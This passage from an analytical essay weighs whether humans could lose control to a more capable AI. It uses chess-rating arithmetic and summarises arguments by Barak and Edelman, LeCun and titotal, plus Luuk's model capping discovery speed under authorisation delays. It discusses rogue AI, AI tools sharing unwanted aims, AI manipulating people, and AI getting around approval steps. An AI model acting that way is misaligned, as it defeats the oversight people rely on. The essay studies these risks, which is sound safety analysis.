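People in a real conflict would use every AI tool they had, whereas a chess player who consults an engine is cheating. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between people with AI tools and an AI that makes its own long-term plans. They define a tool as a system with short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, so people can check its results without waiting years. They argue that people could lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were much more useful than such tools in several important fields.

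They doubt that this will happen. Researchers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system and use them as tools, and it is usually easier to check a solution than to find one. LeCun similarly suggests that an AI that tried to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which he expects to be at least as smart.

In rating terms, tools could matter more than an extra queen. If titotal copied the moves of a second Stockfish, the 2,449-point gap would disappear and his expected score would be one half. If his engine were 400 points weaker than his opponent's, his expected score would be 9.1%. With such tools, the result would depend mainly on the gap between the two machines, which could be small if both sides have similar technology.

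A human partner may add nothing to a chess engine's play. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that a human partner would help. Humman offers to partner with Assi, but Assi could answer any chess question himself faster than he could explain it to Humman.

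However, people can benefit from a tool without improving its play, as long as it is strong enough and works for them. Chess engines play for whoever runs them, but a powerful AI tool might have the same training, flaws or unwanted aims as the system it is supposed to stop. Barak and Edelman expect systems with short-term training to be safer in this respect, although they admit that such training could produce long-term goals by accident. titotal suggests that people might defeat a rogue AI with help from a less intelligent AI that they can control. Tools that people can't trust don't narrow the rating gap.

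### A cap on the speed of discovery

Many accounts of how an AI might win involve new technology, so it matters how much faster a more intelligent system could make discoveries. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer uses a simple model to derive an upper limit on this speedup. Luuk separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions a system is able and allowed to take. In this model, if two systems have the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose hypotheses pass a test more often.

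In the model, an agent has an intelligence level β between 0 and 1 and repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that would work. The chance that a pick succeeds is therefore

β + (1 − β) × r

Every test takes the same time for every agent, so one agent's speed-up over another is the ratio of their chances. The table gives the speed-up of an agent with β = 0.9 over one with β = 0.1.

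| Share of hypotheses that would work | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 8.3 |
| Close to zero | 9.0 |

Luuk's simulations compared two agents with intelligence levels of 0.9 and 0.1. The more intelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the speed-up never exceeds the ratio of the two levels. When each test took 100 units of time, to represent physical experiments, the more intelligent agent still needed 979 units, compared with 8,753 for the other. With fast digital tests, the times were 10.5 and 90.3 units.

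Luuk also added authorisation delays at ten important steps. In the digital version, these slowed the more intelligent agent by a factor of almost five and the less intelligent one by only 1.6, because the more intelligent agent had wasted so little time before. It was still nearly three times as fast as the other. The agents in the model can't avoid the delays, so the result doesn't apply to an AI that finds a way around them.

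The cap follows from how the model defines intelligence. Since β is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so an agent at 0.1 can never be more than ten times slower than a perfect one. If ordinary people were at 0.009 instead, the agent at 0.9 could be at most 100 times faster than them. Luuk runs this case too, but nobody has measured β for people or for any AI. The simulations use the same rule for choosing hypotheses, so they aren't independent evidence for the cap.

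The model also leaves out some of the most important things intelligence might do. A smarter scientist could design an experiment that tests many ideas at once, or build an instrument that makes later tests much faster. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption and accepts that better instruments could shorten tests, although someone would first have to develop and check them. He also agrees that progress could be very fast in purely digital fields, where tests take almost no time.

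Most importantly, the cap limits speed, not the chance of winning. The model has no opponent, and all the agents eventually make about the same amount of progress. Suppose two rivals make discoveries at random moments, one nine times as fast as the other. If a single discovery decides the conflict, the slower side has a 10% chance of making it first. If the winner is the first to make ten discoveries, the slower side's chance is about 1 in 250,000.
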